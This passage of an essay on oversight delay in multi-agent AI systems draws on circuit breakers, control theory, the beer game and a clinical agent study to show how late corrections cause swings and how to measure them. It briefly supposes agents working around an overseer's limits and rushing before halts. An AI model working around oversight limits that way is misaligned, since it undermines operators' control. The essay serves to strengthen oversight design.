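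*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With a breaker, prices become more volatile as they near the trigger, and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) studies traders who sell early to get ahead of others. A breaker can discourage this if a later shock is fairly likely. If that shock is unlikely, a tight breaker can encourage early selling, because it limits early sellers' losses if they turn out to be wrong.

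The data partly support these models. Chen and colleagues found that in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, volatility and volume rose as the market neared a trigger. Large falls are volatile even without a breaker, so this is weak evidence at best. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* finds signs of a rush in Chinese index futures. In the nine laboratory markets of *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, participants traded earlier when the rules included a full closure. Prices strayed no further from the asset's true value, though, so people can rush without doing much damage.

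Other studies find no rush to trade as a limit or halt approaches. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that daily limits calmed trading. Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect at the Tokyo opening, though they caution that continuous trading might be different. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, says in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the four US halts of March 2020.

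The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a panel of US exchanges and trading firms, also examined those halts. It argues that the triggers at 7 and 13 per cent did not attract prices, because the market kept falling after the first halt and then stopped short of the second trigger. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 7 per cent halt can happen only once a day, so once it was over nobody had a reason to rush towards or away from that trigger. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush in the shares themselves.

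The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement. The clearest signs of a rush come from markets where the next trigger meant closure for the day, while a typical Tokyo pause lasts three minutes. The gap between triggers probably matters too. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading for the day. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of price, which reduces the rush in the paper's model. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen suggests looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working before closing it.

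### From traders to AI agents

Trading programs resemble AI agents in the ways that matter most when oversight is delayed. They act faster than people can follow, respond to the same signals and change one another's surroundings. They are also hard to stop all at once. In March 2020 the share markets halted automatically, but staff at the futures exchange heard about the halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. If an operator's agents work through several platforms, the slowest platform will probably determine how long it takes to stop them all.

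Whether AI agents would rush to act before a halt depends on what they would lose by waiting. An agent that has a deadline or is competing for limited stock has a reason to act early if it knows what triggers the halt. An agent that can resume its task later has much less reason to. In the marketplace, violations overshoot the threshold by their rate of rise times the delay. With a two-hour delay, if the expectation of a halt tripled that rate near the threshold, from 10 to 30 violations an hour, the peak would be 60 above the threshold instead of 20.

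The benefits of a pause may transfer to an agent marketplace less well than the risks. In Tokyo, pauses worked because traders used the time to place orders against the price move. Nobody profits in the same way from opposing an outbreak of fake orders, so a pause in the marketplace is useful only if the overseer uses it to act, such as by removing the trick that agents are copying. Stopping a price fall also does harm when the fall is a correct response to bad news, but this objection has little force against stopping fraud. The Chinese evidence is the hardest to apply, because individual investors dominate that market and their panic may be a poor guide to how software behaves.

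Restarting a market seems more comparable to restarting a multi-agent system. After the halts of March 2020, funds listed on exchanges that could extend the reopening auction were less likely to need another pause soon afterwards. The futures exchange now reopens five minutes before the stock markets so that its prices can guide them. An operator could similarly readmit a small fraction of the agents first and watch what they do.

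### When a hard stop is worth the swings

The analysis so far counts a swing below the target as a failure, which makes sense when overshoot and undershoot do about the same harm. A strong on-off rule looks much better if violations above some level cause permanent harm, such as leaked medical records, while too much enforcement only delays honest trade. Violations are above the threshold for u/(u + v) of the time, so a faster fall reduces the share of time spent in the dangerous range but makes the swing larger. They are above it half the time with a fall of 10 an hour, a quarter of the time with 30, and a tenth of the time with 90, although the trough is then 180 below the target.

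A stronger response can't lower the peak, so the trigger has to be below the dangerous level. If violations rise by 10 an hour and the delay is two hours, the trigger should be at least 20 violations below that level. For behaviour that spreads by copying, the gap has to be much wider. At a growth rate of 0.2 per hour and a delay of four hours, the overseer has to act by the time the deviation reaches 45 per cent of the dangerous level.

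False alarms are also easier to accept. Halting is worthwhile if pH > C, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that halting would prevent, and C is the loss that halting causes. If H is a thousand times C, halting is right even if only one alarm in 500 is real. This calculation doesn't hold if halting does permanent damage, for example by cutting off an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records. The exception for pilots in flight exists for the same reason.

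Planning a stop in advance matters because a system without a planned stop may break down and stop anyway. The official inquiry into the 1987 stock market crash, which the MWCB Working Group quotes, observed that the disorder had acted as improvised circuit breakers. It preferred planned and coordinated ones to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The attack on Hugging Face also ended in an unplanned way.

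A threshold that counts harmful actions can't prevent the harm done by the first one. If one agent can delete a customer's only backup, a halt after the first deletion is too late for that customer, however short the delay. The system has to block such actions or require approval before they run.

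## Correction rules that allow for the delay

When behaviour only has to stay near a target, an overseer can make corrections as it goes. Besides the latest count, it can use the sum of past deviations, how fast the deviation is changing, or a forecast of the deviation when the correction takes effect.

### Phillips's three corrections

The economist A. W. Phillips is best known for the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. He had trained as an electrical engineer, and in papers of 1954 and 1957 he applied control engineering to a national economy. In his model, the government observes the shortfall *e* between desired and actual production, and sets out to add demand equal to

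f_p × *e* + f_i × ∫*e* dt + f_d × d*e*/dt.

The factor f_p sets the proportional correction, f_i sets an *integral* correction based on the accumulated shortfall, and f_d sets a *derivative* correction based on how fast the shortfall is changing. *If Bill Phillips were Governor ...?* (Scobie, 2020) traces a line from this work to the Taylor rule, which became central banks' main guide for setting interest rates. In a simple version, the bank raises its rate by half a point for each point of excess inflation and half a point for each point of excess output.

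Each unit of income in Phillips's example leads to three-quarters of a unit of further spending, so if demand falls by 1, production eventually falls by 4. Proportional correction reduces that loss to 1/(0.25 + f_p), where f_p is the correction factor. The loss is 1.33 when f_p is 0.5, 0.44 when it is 2 and 0.12 when it is 8. It never reaches zero, because the government would stop adding demand if the shortfall disappeared. The marketplace had the same fault when it settled at 271 violations instead of 200.

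Integral correction removes the lasting shortfall, because it keeps growing until the shortfall is gone, but it makes swings more likely. Suppose that production follows demand with an average lag of three months, that policy takes effect with an average lag of six, and that both are exponential lags. With time in years, the usual exponential guess gives

λ³ + (3 + 8f_d)λ² + (2 + 8f_p)λ + 8f_i = 0.

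The economy settles only if the product of the two middle coefficients is larger than the last one, which puts a ceiling on the integral factor:

| Proportional factor | Derivative factor | Ceiling on the integral factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

Stability also depends on the form of the lags. Phillips used single exponential lags in 1954 and chains of three in 1957. Bueno reran both versions in *Stabilization Policy Debate, Control Theory and System Dynamics Methodology*, with equal proportional and integral factors of 0.5, 2 and 8. Larger factors worked better with single lags, but with chains of three, a factor of 8 produced explosive swings. With the lags used for the table, the system settles at equal factors of any size if each lag is single, but not at factors above about 0.92 if each lag is split into three equal stages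 with the same total.

Phillips concluded that a correction should begin to act as soon as possible, and that the time it takes to reach full effect matters much less. If a long wait is unavoidable, he wrote, "it is better that the effect, when it does come, should be gradual". His worst case was a long wait followed by an abrupt correction, which closely fits a penalty that waits a week for approval and then applies in full.

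### Accumulated deviations

If each limit in the marketplace also removes 5 per cent of the running total of past deviations, the count eventually settles at 200 despite the lasting push. The three-hour delay leaves little room to raise that percentage. The swings stop dying out at about 12 per cent, or at about 10.5 per cent under a rule that uses only the running total.

The running total does harm after a temporary disturbance because it guarantees overshoot. When violations jumped to 300 and began to fade, 244 excess violations built up in the three hours before the first limit took effect. The total can return to zero only if violations later fall below the target by a total of 244. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car that can't hold 60 on a climb and makes up for it by doing 80 down the other side.

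The total also keeps growing when the harshest limit is already in force and the overseer has no stronger correction to give. Every further hour of excess adds to a total that later has to come back down. Engineers call this *windup*, and they usually prevent it by freezing the total while the correction is at its maximum. A delay causes a milder form of the same problem, because the total keeps growing after the overseer has issued a sufficient correction but before it affects the agents.

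Some overseers follow an integral rule without anyone having chosen one. Scobie reports the economist Adrian Pagan's remark that integral control is basically a rule about a stock. A government that targets a fixed ratio of debt to GDP is therefore using integral control, since debt accumulates from past deficits. A platform that holds its agents to a monthly total of violations does much the same.

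### The rate of change

An excess of 100 violations calls for a stronger response if it is rising than if it is already falling. Derivative correction makes that distinction, and American Scientist describes it as a remedy for the oscillation that integral correction tends to cause. It also suggests a way to deal with delay, which is to take the old count and extend its slope towards the present. If the overseer extends the slope over a fraction r of the delay, the smallest delay equation becomes

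*x*′(t) = −k × [*x*(t − T) + rT × *x*′(t − T)].

Setting λ = iω gives the new ceilings.

| Share of the delay covered by the slope | Ceiling on kT | Largest stable gain per hour at a six-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| A quarter | 1.82 | 0.30 |
| Half | 1.55 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Extrapolating a little from an old count to bring it up to date raises the ceiling by about 16 per cent, but extending the slope over the whole delay lowers the ceiling by 40 per cent. When the count swings quickly, the old slope comes from a phase that has already ended, and the overseer's own corrections often cause the steepest slopes.

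Extending the latest hourly change three hours ahead also amplifies noise. The resulting forecast varies by about 71 violations by chance, five times as much as the hourly count itself, so an overseer that relied on it would spend much of its effort correcting random fluctuations.

Derivative correction is most useful when bad behaviour spreads by copying. A proportional rule could then work only if the growth rate times the delay, gT, was below 1. With a derivative term the equation is

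*x*′(t) = g × *x*(t) − k × *x*(t − T) − h × *x*′(t − T),

and the limit on gT rises to 2. At a growth rate of 0.2 per hour, the longest workable delay therefore doubles from five hours to ten. The safe range is very narrow, though. With a delay of seven and a half hours and h = 0.75, the gain has to lie between 0.20 and 0.22 per hour, and the deviation grows about four and a half times before the first correction takes effect.

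Evidence from economic models is more favourable. Scobie cites 1980 simulations by Spencer and Grimes in which derivative-based policy usually stabilised the economy better than the alternatives. How well this result applies to an overseer of AI agents depends on how soon the overseer's corrections start to take effect.

### Long lags and unpredictable lags

*Stabilization Policy and Lags* (Cooper and Fischer, 1972), a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that longer lags call for stronger correction and that only unpredictable lags call for weaker correction. This seems to contradict the delay equations.

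In their model, a share β of each deviation carries over into the next period, much as in the marketplace, and new random shocks arrive every period. Policy responds to the last deviation and to its latest change. The effects of each policy action then fade by a factor λ per period, so a larger λ means a longer lag. When β and λ are constant, the rule that removes everything except the newest shock has

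proportional factor = β/(1 − β) and derivative factor = βλ/((1 − β)(1 − λ)).

With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, these factors are 1 and 4. If λ rises to 0.9, the derivative factor rises to 9.

For example, half of a single shock of 10 would carry over into the next period, so policy has to remove 5 then. Only a tenth of any action works at once, so policy has to push by 50. The rest of that push would drive output below target in the following period, so policy reverses by 40. The two actions cancel exactly, and the deviation disappears after one period.

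Cooper and Fischer's result depends on policy having some effect in the same period. A longer lag in their model makes this immediate effect smaller but doesn't postpone it, so a stronger response can compensate. Under a fixed delay, even the strongest response has no immediate effect. The result therefore applies to a correction that starts quickly and builds up slowly, while the ceilings from the delay equations apply to one that waits in a queue.

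Cooper and Fischer then let β vary at random, which makes the timing and strength of policy unpredictable. They calculated the best rule for a two-stage lag with average β = 0.5 and λ = 0.8:

| Variance of β | Proportional factor | Derivative factor | Variance of output, best rule | Variance of output, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 14.4 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 0.0035 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
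| 0.0076 | 0.7 | 6.75 | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| 0.0278 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

As lags become less predictable, the best derivative factor falls by four-fifths, while the best proportional factor rises at first and then falls. Unpredictable lags make the latest deviation a less reliable guide to the latest shock, and they affect the change between two deviations twice, once through each deviation. The reduction in variance from policy also shrinks, from 17 per cent to 5 per cent. Doing nothing is still never the best choice, because a weak enough correction always reduces the variance as long as deviations tend to persist, as it did in the marketplace.

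### Counting corrections already on their way

Much of the overshoot in the marketplace came from correcting the same excess several times. An overseer that keeps a list of its own pending corrections can avoid this.

Take correction in rounds with no carry-over to complicate it, and suppose that a correction *u* issued in round t first shows up in the count for round t + 3. The two corrections before it are then still pending, which makes the deviation

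*x*(t+1) = *x*(t) − *u*(t−2).

The simple rule *u*(t) = 0.8 × *x*(t) is unstable here, because the ceiling for a delay of two rounds is 0.618. The alternative is to subtract the pending corrections before setting the next one:

*u*(t) = 0.8 × [*x*(t) − *u*(t−1) − *u*(t−2)].

The bracketed term is the deviation that will remain in round t + 2, after both pending corrections have taken effect. The new correction removes 80 per cent of it, leaving 20 per cent in round t + 3.

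| Round | Deviation, simple rule | Deviation, counting pending corrections | Correction issued when counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −60 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −140 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | −156 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 215 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are identical until round 3 because counting pending corrections removes the delay from the feedback but not from the response to a new disturbance.

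In the original marketplace, the forecast also has to allow for violations that fade without correction. An overseer with the same gain of 0.5 and the same three-hour wait would then bring violations from 264 in hour 2 to 219, 206 and 202, compared with 201, 161 and 137 under the original rule.

The engineer Otto Smith published a general version of this method in 1957. A *Smith predictor* runs two copies of a model of the process, one with the delay and one without, and adds the difference between their outputs to the latest measurement. The controller then treats the result as the current state. In the example without carry-over, the difference equals the sum of the pending corrections, so the two methods are the same.

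A predictor works well only if its estimate of the delay is accurate. The next table gives the upper limit on the gain when the overseer always assumes a delay of two rounds.

| Actual delay | Ceiling, simple rule | Ceiling, counting two pending corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 rounds | 0.62 | 2 |
| 3 rounds | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The gain of 0.8 becomes unstable if the assumed delay is wrong by one round in either direction. Counting pending corrections still tolerates a higher gain than the simple rule if the delay is longer than assumed, but a lower gain if the delay is shorter, because the overseer then subtracts corrections that have already taken effect. The delay could be shorter than assumed when agents react to the announcement of a limit, as bond markets react to forward guidance from a central bank.

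Misjudging the strength of corrections does less damage to stability. If agents work around the limits so that each correction has only half the effect the overseer expects, the deviation still shrinks, but by 19 per cent a round instead of 80. The swings start to grow only if corrections are a little more than twice as strong as expected.

A constant source of new violations causes a different error. If it adds 10 violations every round, the count under this rule settles 32.5 above the target, because the overseer keeps expecting pending corrections to lower the count when they only offset the new violations. Under a simple rule with a safe gain of 0.4, the count would settle 25 above the target. The overseer can fix this error by recording how far its forecasts miss and adding the average miss to the next forecast, which amounts to an integral correction.

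Forecasting is hardest when bad behaviour spreads. Smith's original method fails there because any small difference between the model and reality grows in the copy without the delay. A forecast that restarts from each new count can in principle stabilise the population at any delay. But at a growth rate of 0.2 per hour and a delay of ten hours, it multiplies an error in the count by 7.4, so a chance variation of 14 violations becomes an error of about 100. An overseer that estimates the growth rate at 0.22 instead of 0.2 will also forecast 22 per cent too much growth.

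### Orders in transit

People are bad at accounting for what they have ordered but not yet received. John Sterman of MIT showed this in 1989 with the beer game, in which players manage a supply chain from a retailer to a brewery. Each player orders beer from the next company up the chain and receives it some weeks later. Customer demand rises only once, from four cases a week to eight. Orders nevertheless swung widely, and the teams' costs averaged about ten times what a sensible ordering rule would have produced. Sterman fitted an equation to the players' choices and found that, on average, they accounted for only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

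In the example in rounds, with a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two rounds, an overseer that ignores pending corrections causes growing swings. Counting a third of them is enough to keep the loop stable, but it still overshoots and settles slowly. The swings repeat about every eight and a half rounds, and each is about half the size of the last. Counting all the pending corrections removes the swings.

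Bueno argues that ignoring the delay is harmful because people revise their expectations faster than the supply line can deliver. In his model of investment, slower revision made production steadier. This is a reason to lower the gain when nobody can keep a reliable list of pending corrections.

Language models seem to share this weakness, according to evidence cited in the study of typhoon warnings. If the overseer is an ordinary program, it can keep an exact list of pending corrections. If it is a language model, the operator could have software compute the pending total and show it next to the latest count. Telling the model that its information is old would probably help less, because it would still have to work out the effect of its earlier corrections.

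### A correction of uncertain strength

Even an overseer with perfect timing may not know how well a correction will work. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that this kind of uncertainty calls for a smaller correction. Suppose the deviation is *x* and a correction of size *u* removes *m* × *u*, where *m* averages 1 but varies with standard deviation s. The average squared deviation afterwards is

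(*x* − *u*)² + s² × *u*².

A larger correction reduces the average deviation through the first term, but it adds variance through the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives −2(*x* − *u*) + 2s²*u* = 0, so the best correction is

*u* = *x*/(1 + s²).

Suppose violations are 100 above target and a correction is equally likely to have half or one and a half times the effect the overseer intends. Then s is 0.5 and the best correction is 80, which leaves violations either 60 above the target or 20 below, with an average square of 2,000. A full correction of 100 leaves them 50 above or 50 below, with an average square of 2,500. If a correction is instead equally likely to have no effect or twice the intended effect, the best size falls to 50, and a full correction gives the same average square as no correction.

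The formula applies only to uncertainty about the correction's effect. New shocks that raise or lower violations add the same variance whatever the overseer does, so they don't change the best correction size if they are unrelated to *m*. If corrections work best when violations turn out worse than expected, the best correction is larger than the formula gives.

A more cautious correction is the wrong response to uncertainty when it lets the problem grow. When copying grew at 0.2 per hour and the delay was four hours, the workable gains ran from 0.20 to 0.28. An operator who started at 0.24 and cut it by a fifth, following Brainard's formula for s = 0.5, would end up at 0.192, which is too low to stop the outbreak. Brainard's calculation covers a single correction, treats misses in both directions as equally bad, and leaves out what happens after a deviation goes uncorrected. In an outbreak,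 it is better to respond to uncertainty by shortening the delay or halting the agents.

### Going back to an earlier version

An overseer can also leave a process alone while it runs, then compare the versions it has produced and keep the best. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) compared this with active steering. The paper's system, Pythia, uses a language model to find symptoms in doctors' notes. After each round, other agents study the errors and rewrite the model's instructions. Pythia started with only the name of a symptom and went through seven versions. It learned from 200 notes and was tested on another 200.

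Several of the rewrites made performance worse. For brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, the share of true cases that the model found swung between all and none. The system would tighten its criteria to avoid false alarms, miss real cases, and then loosen the criteria too far.

Cagan and colleagues then tried two kinds of oversight. A guiding agent checked the results every round and, if they had not improved, told the system to try another direction. A selector agent waited until all seven versions existed, then picked the one that scored best on the first 200 notes. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes. A perfect score is 1, and a high score requires finding most true cases while raising few false alarms.

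| Symptom | Share of notes | Seventh version | Best with guiding agent | Selector's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Selection beat steering on two symptoms and tied on the third. But the selector chose the first version every time, so stopping after one round would have given the same results. For brain fog, the second version would have scored 0.44. The selector missed it because only about six of the 200 test notes mentioned the symptom, so a single note could change the share of cases found by 17 percentage points.

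The experiment provides little evidence about delay, because the guiding agent acted after every round on current results and nobody varied how late it acted. Cagan and colleagues report that the guiding agent reduced the swings on the notes it learned from. Its instructions fitted those notes too closely and then failed on new ones. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the laboratory's own summary, wrongly says that steering failed by making the swings worse.

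Selection still has an advantage whatever the cause of the swings, because the selector's decision never feeds back into the versions it compares. A late decision therefore can't cause an oscillation among them. However, every version has to run before the overseer acts. This is harmless when the versions are drafts tested on old notes, but in a live marketplace the bad versions would do damage in the meantime. An operator there could save configurations and return to one that had worked, but only if the agents and their tricks had not changed much since.

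## How to test whether oversight is stabilising

A rule that allows for delay works only if the operator knows the delay and the gain. The operator has to measure both, because mathematical studies can't supply them for a particular system. Itkin's equation in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), for example, takes both as given.

### Timing each part of the loop

For every correction, the log should record when the behaviour occurred, when the overseer observed it, when the overseer decided on a response, when it enforced that response, and when the agents' behaviour changed. It should also record the size of the correction.

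Suppose an overseer makes 100 corrections in a week, of which 70 are automatic limits and 30 are suspensions. Each suspension needs a person's approval and removes four times as many violations as a limit does.

| Stage | Limit | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| From behaviour to observation | 45 min | 45 min |
| From observation to decision | 5 min | 10 h 5 min |
| From decision to enforcement | 10 min | 10 min |
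| From enforcement to the agents' response | 1 h | 1 h |
| Total | 2 h | 12 h |

The stability rule uses the average delay weighted by the amount of correction. The suspensions make 120 units of correction with a 12-hour delay, and the limits make 70 units with a 2-hour delay, so the weighted average is (70 × 2 + 120 × 12)/190, or 8.3 hours. The median delay of two hours and the plain average of five hours both understate it.

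Any report should show the slowest cases separately, for instance by giving the delay that one correction in twenty exceeds. It should also include cases still waiting for approval. These have no finishing time yet, and leaving them out makes the average delay look shortest just when the queue is growing.

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they escalate or override one. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The operator can also use planted errors to measure how long the overseer takes to respond, because the operator knows exactly when each one began.

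### Changing corrections on purpose

The agents' response is the hardest stage to time because no log entry marks it. Making a small random change to the correction can show when and how strongly agents respond.

In the marketplace, the operator could toss a coin every hour to decide whether to set the limit to remove ten more or ten fewer violations than the rule requires. After a few weeks, the operator would compare the violation counts that followed heads with those that followed tails. The coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the market, so any lasting difference comes from the limit.

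With the original overseer, the difference would be zero for the first three hours after the toss because of the delay. The stricter limit would then lower the count by 20 in hour 3, 16 in hour 4 and 13 in hour 5. The drop of 20 in hour 3 means that limits work as intended. If it were only 14, agents would be partly working around them, and the real gain would be 0.35 instead of 0.5.

The operator has to measure the gain from those first hours. By hour 6 the overseer is reacting to the lower counts that the stricter limit produced, so it loosens again. The difference disappears, and by hour 8 the stricter limit has raised the count by 13.

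If chance moves the count by about 14 each hour, 400 hours of coin tosses would measure the drop of 20 to within about 6. Comparing each count with a forecast based on earlier counts would narrow that margin to about 3.

### From measurements to a stability margin

Suppose a test like this puts the combined gain of the limits and suspensions at 0.15 per hour, and that violations neither fade nor spread by themselves. With a delay of 8.3 hours, gain times delay is 0.15 × 8.3, or about 1.25. The threshold for instability is 1.57, so either the gain or the delay could rise by about a quarter and the loop would still be stable.

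That margin is cautious because the delays are spread out. Solving the equation with both delays, two hours and twelve, gives a true ceiling on the gain of 0.27 per hour, 80 per cent above the current setting. The other averages overstate the ceiling. The plain average of five hours gives 0.31, and the median gives 0.79. An operator who trusted the plain average and doubled the gain to 0.30 would set off growing swings.

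### Why ordinary correlations mislead

Searching old logs to see whether violations are lower when limits are tighter, instead of running these tests, can give the wrong answer about whether oversight is stabilising. The table shows the marketplace under random hourly shocks with four different overseers. The third column is the correlation between the strictness of the limit in force and the number of violations in the same hour.

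| Gain | Delay | Correlation | Size of swings, compared with no overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 hour | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 hour | +0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 3 hours | +0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 3 hours | −0.33 | 1.14 |

The first overseer removes exactly the four-fifths of each deviation that would have carried over. This leaves only the newest shock, which is unrelated to the limit, so the most effective overseer in the table appears to have no effect. The next two remove only part of the excess they respond to, so tight limits coincide with high violation counts and seem to cause them. The last overseer is the only one that enlarges the swings. It pushes violations past the target, so it is also the only one whose tight limits coincide with low counts, which is the correlation a manager would hope to see.

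Economists ran into this problem when they tried to judge monetary policy. The blog post *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes Alan Walters, who observed in 1966 that under a perfectly successful monetary authority, money growth would vary while income growth would not. In 1972, Maurice Peston analysed the correlation between policy and its targets.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated the problem with a controller that responds to accumulated error. The controller reduced the effect of a random disturbance by a factor of 23. The correlation between its correction and the outcome was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between the correction and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance reaches the controller only through the outcome. An operator couldn't calculate the second correlation,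 because a log doesn't record what the agents would have done without oversight.

Shifting the data to allow for a delay doesn't solve the problem. Kennaway found that while the loop was stable, a delay made little difference to the correlations, even those between one quantity and a later value of another.

A statistical model can do better than a simple correlation. In the marketplace, a regression on the previous hour's count and the limit would recover the limit's true effect, because the agents carry over only the previous hour's behaviour. If they also had a three-hour rhythm of their own, that rhythm would appear in the regression as an effect of the limit, since the limit always follows the count from three hours earlier. The coin toss prevents this error by breaking the link between the limit and the earlier count.

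### Comparing groups of agents

An operator can use coin tosses to measure the oversight loop, but not to find out what would happen without it. That requires several separate copies of the marketplace, with the same mix of models, instructions and demand, each randomly assigned a delay, a gain or no overseer. Adding delay is easy because software can hold corrections back.

For the marketplace under random shocks, the equation predicts these amplification ratios:

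| Delay | Gain 0.2 | Gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 hours | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 5 hours | 1.01 | Swings keep growing |

The pattern across delays is more informative than any single result. The stronger overseer does better than the weaker one with a one-hour delay but worse with a three-hour delay. If delay did no harm, the ranking should not change.

Each run has to last many times as long as the delay, and collecting data more often doesn't make up for a short run. Kennaway's simulations had a million time steps each, but the disturbance changed so slowly that each simulation was about as informative as 1,900 independent observations. In the marketplace, an experiment would need roughly 2,300 hours with the original overseer and another 2,300 without one to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the 14 per cent increase in swings. That would take three months with one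 pair of marketplaces, or about five days with twenty pairs.

Before the first run, the operator should write down the main outcome, such as the standard deviation of hourly violations, and how to score awkward cases. Itkin's study of 400 factual questions fixed its conditions in advance, but abstentions still left the result inconclusive. The plan should also count every run that an operator has to stop early as a failure, because excluding these runs would remove the worst swings from the results.

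The comparison is misleading if the groups affect one another. Suppose two marketplaces would each have 250 violations an hour, and an overseer removes 50 from the first. If 30 of those move to the second, the counts are 200 and 280. The overseer seems to have prevented 80 violations an hour, but it has prevented only 20. Swings can also spread. If agents move to the second marketplace whenever the limit in the first tightens and return when it loosens, both marketplaces swing, and an overseer that causes swings may look harmless. The groups should therefore share no customers, message boards or records of past work.

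An operator with only one marketplace can switch between settings in a random order. Each period has to last many times as long as the oversight delay, and the operator should discard data from the start of each period, when corrections from the previous setting are still arriving.

Withholding correction is unacceptable when agents could do serious or permanent harm, for instance by leaking medical records. The operator can still run the agents without an overseer in a simulation with fake records. In the live system, the operator can compare the current delay with a shorter one, or the current gain with a slightly lower one, and keep the same emergency stop under every setting. That comparison can show which setting is better, but not whether either is better than no oversight.

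### Signs that delay is the cause

When a live system is already swinging, the first step is to find the period by correlating each hour's count with the counts one hour earlier, two hours earlier and so on. Without an overseer, the marketplace's count has a correlation of 0.41 with the count four hours earlier and 0.13 with the count nine hours earlier. With the original overseer, those figures are −0.61 and +0.43. High counts then tend to come about four hours after low ones and about nine hours after other high ones, so the period is about nine hours.

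A delayed proportional correction tends to produce a cycle that lasts about four times the delay. The cycle is shorter if agents also correct themselves, as they do in the marketplace, and longer if bad behaviour spreads by copying. An on-off rule produces a cycle at least four times as long as the delay. Because the period varies so much, finding one in the right range is only weak evidence that delayed oversight is causing the cycle.

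Changing the loop's delay or gain gives stronger evidence. In the simple equation with a six-hour delay and a gain of 1/6 per hour, the swings repeat every 28 hours. Adding two hours of delay lengthens that to about 34. Lowering the gain is usually the safer test, because extra delay could push the loop past its stability threshold. If the swings shrink when the gain is lowered, the overseer was probably amplifying them, and if they grow, it was probably damping them. When bad behaviour spreads by copying, though, a lower gain may not stop the growth.

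Several other causes produce similar swings:

| Cause | Usual period | How it differs from late correction |
|---|---|---|
| Daily demand | 24 hours | The period stays the same when the delay changes |
| Agents reacting to one another | Depends on how fast they respond | The swings continue without an overseer |
| Overreaction to current information | Two rounds | Behaviour flips every round, even with no delay |
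| Random sampling by the models | Irregular | The swings don't line up across repeated runs |

An operator can separate the effect of delay from the models' random choice of words by planting the same disturbance at the same hour in many runs and averaging the results. Averaging cancels most of the random swings but preserves the overseer's response to the disturbance, which follows the same course every time. In the marketplace, a planted jump of 100 leads to a trough 63 below the target five hours later, while averaging 25 runs leaves random variation of only about 5.

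Causes can also combine. An overseer with a six-hour delay can nearly triple the size of a daily wave in demand. The swings would keep a 24-hour period whatever the delay, which seems to rule out the overseer as a cause, but they would shrink if the operator lowered the gain.

### From simulation to live use

The most detailed practical advice on testing systems of this kind comes from two reports by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in four stages: simulation, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If results from one stage don't fit those from the previous stage, the operator should find out why before going further.

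They simulate the monitoring and intervention rules as well as the agents, and recommend varying each component. The overseer's delay could be varied too, although this is not among the experiments they list. They also recommend repeating every simulation and warn that short tests can miss behaviour that develops slowly. The baselines they suggest are a single agent, a human team, the theoretical best result and the system's own past performance. A test of oversight also needs a baseline with the same agents and no overseer.

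Two pieces of Reid and colleagues' advice need changing when the concern is delay. The first is to multiply the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor that reflects how far the simulation might be from reality. Below the critical delay, a simulation may show no growing swings, and multiplying a failure rate of zero by any factor still gives zero. It would be better to apply the factor to the delay and run the simulation again. If the operator expects a delay of three hours, for example, the test should also cover five.

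The second is the pilot. Reid and colleagues caution that the closer human oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear later. It can also hide how long oversight will take at full scale, because reviewers who handle a few dozen agents may answer within minutes, while the same team responsible for a thousand may take hours. An operator can reproduce that delay in the pilot by holding corrections back for as long as it expects them to take at full scale, provided the agents can't do serious harm in the meantime.

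In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise testers to introduce faults on purpose, including delayed responses, and to measure whether the whole system contains, amplifies or recovers from them. The faults they describe affect handoffs between agents, memory, tools and outside services, but a tester could delay the overseer's corrections in the same way.

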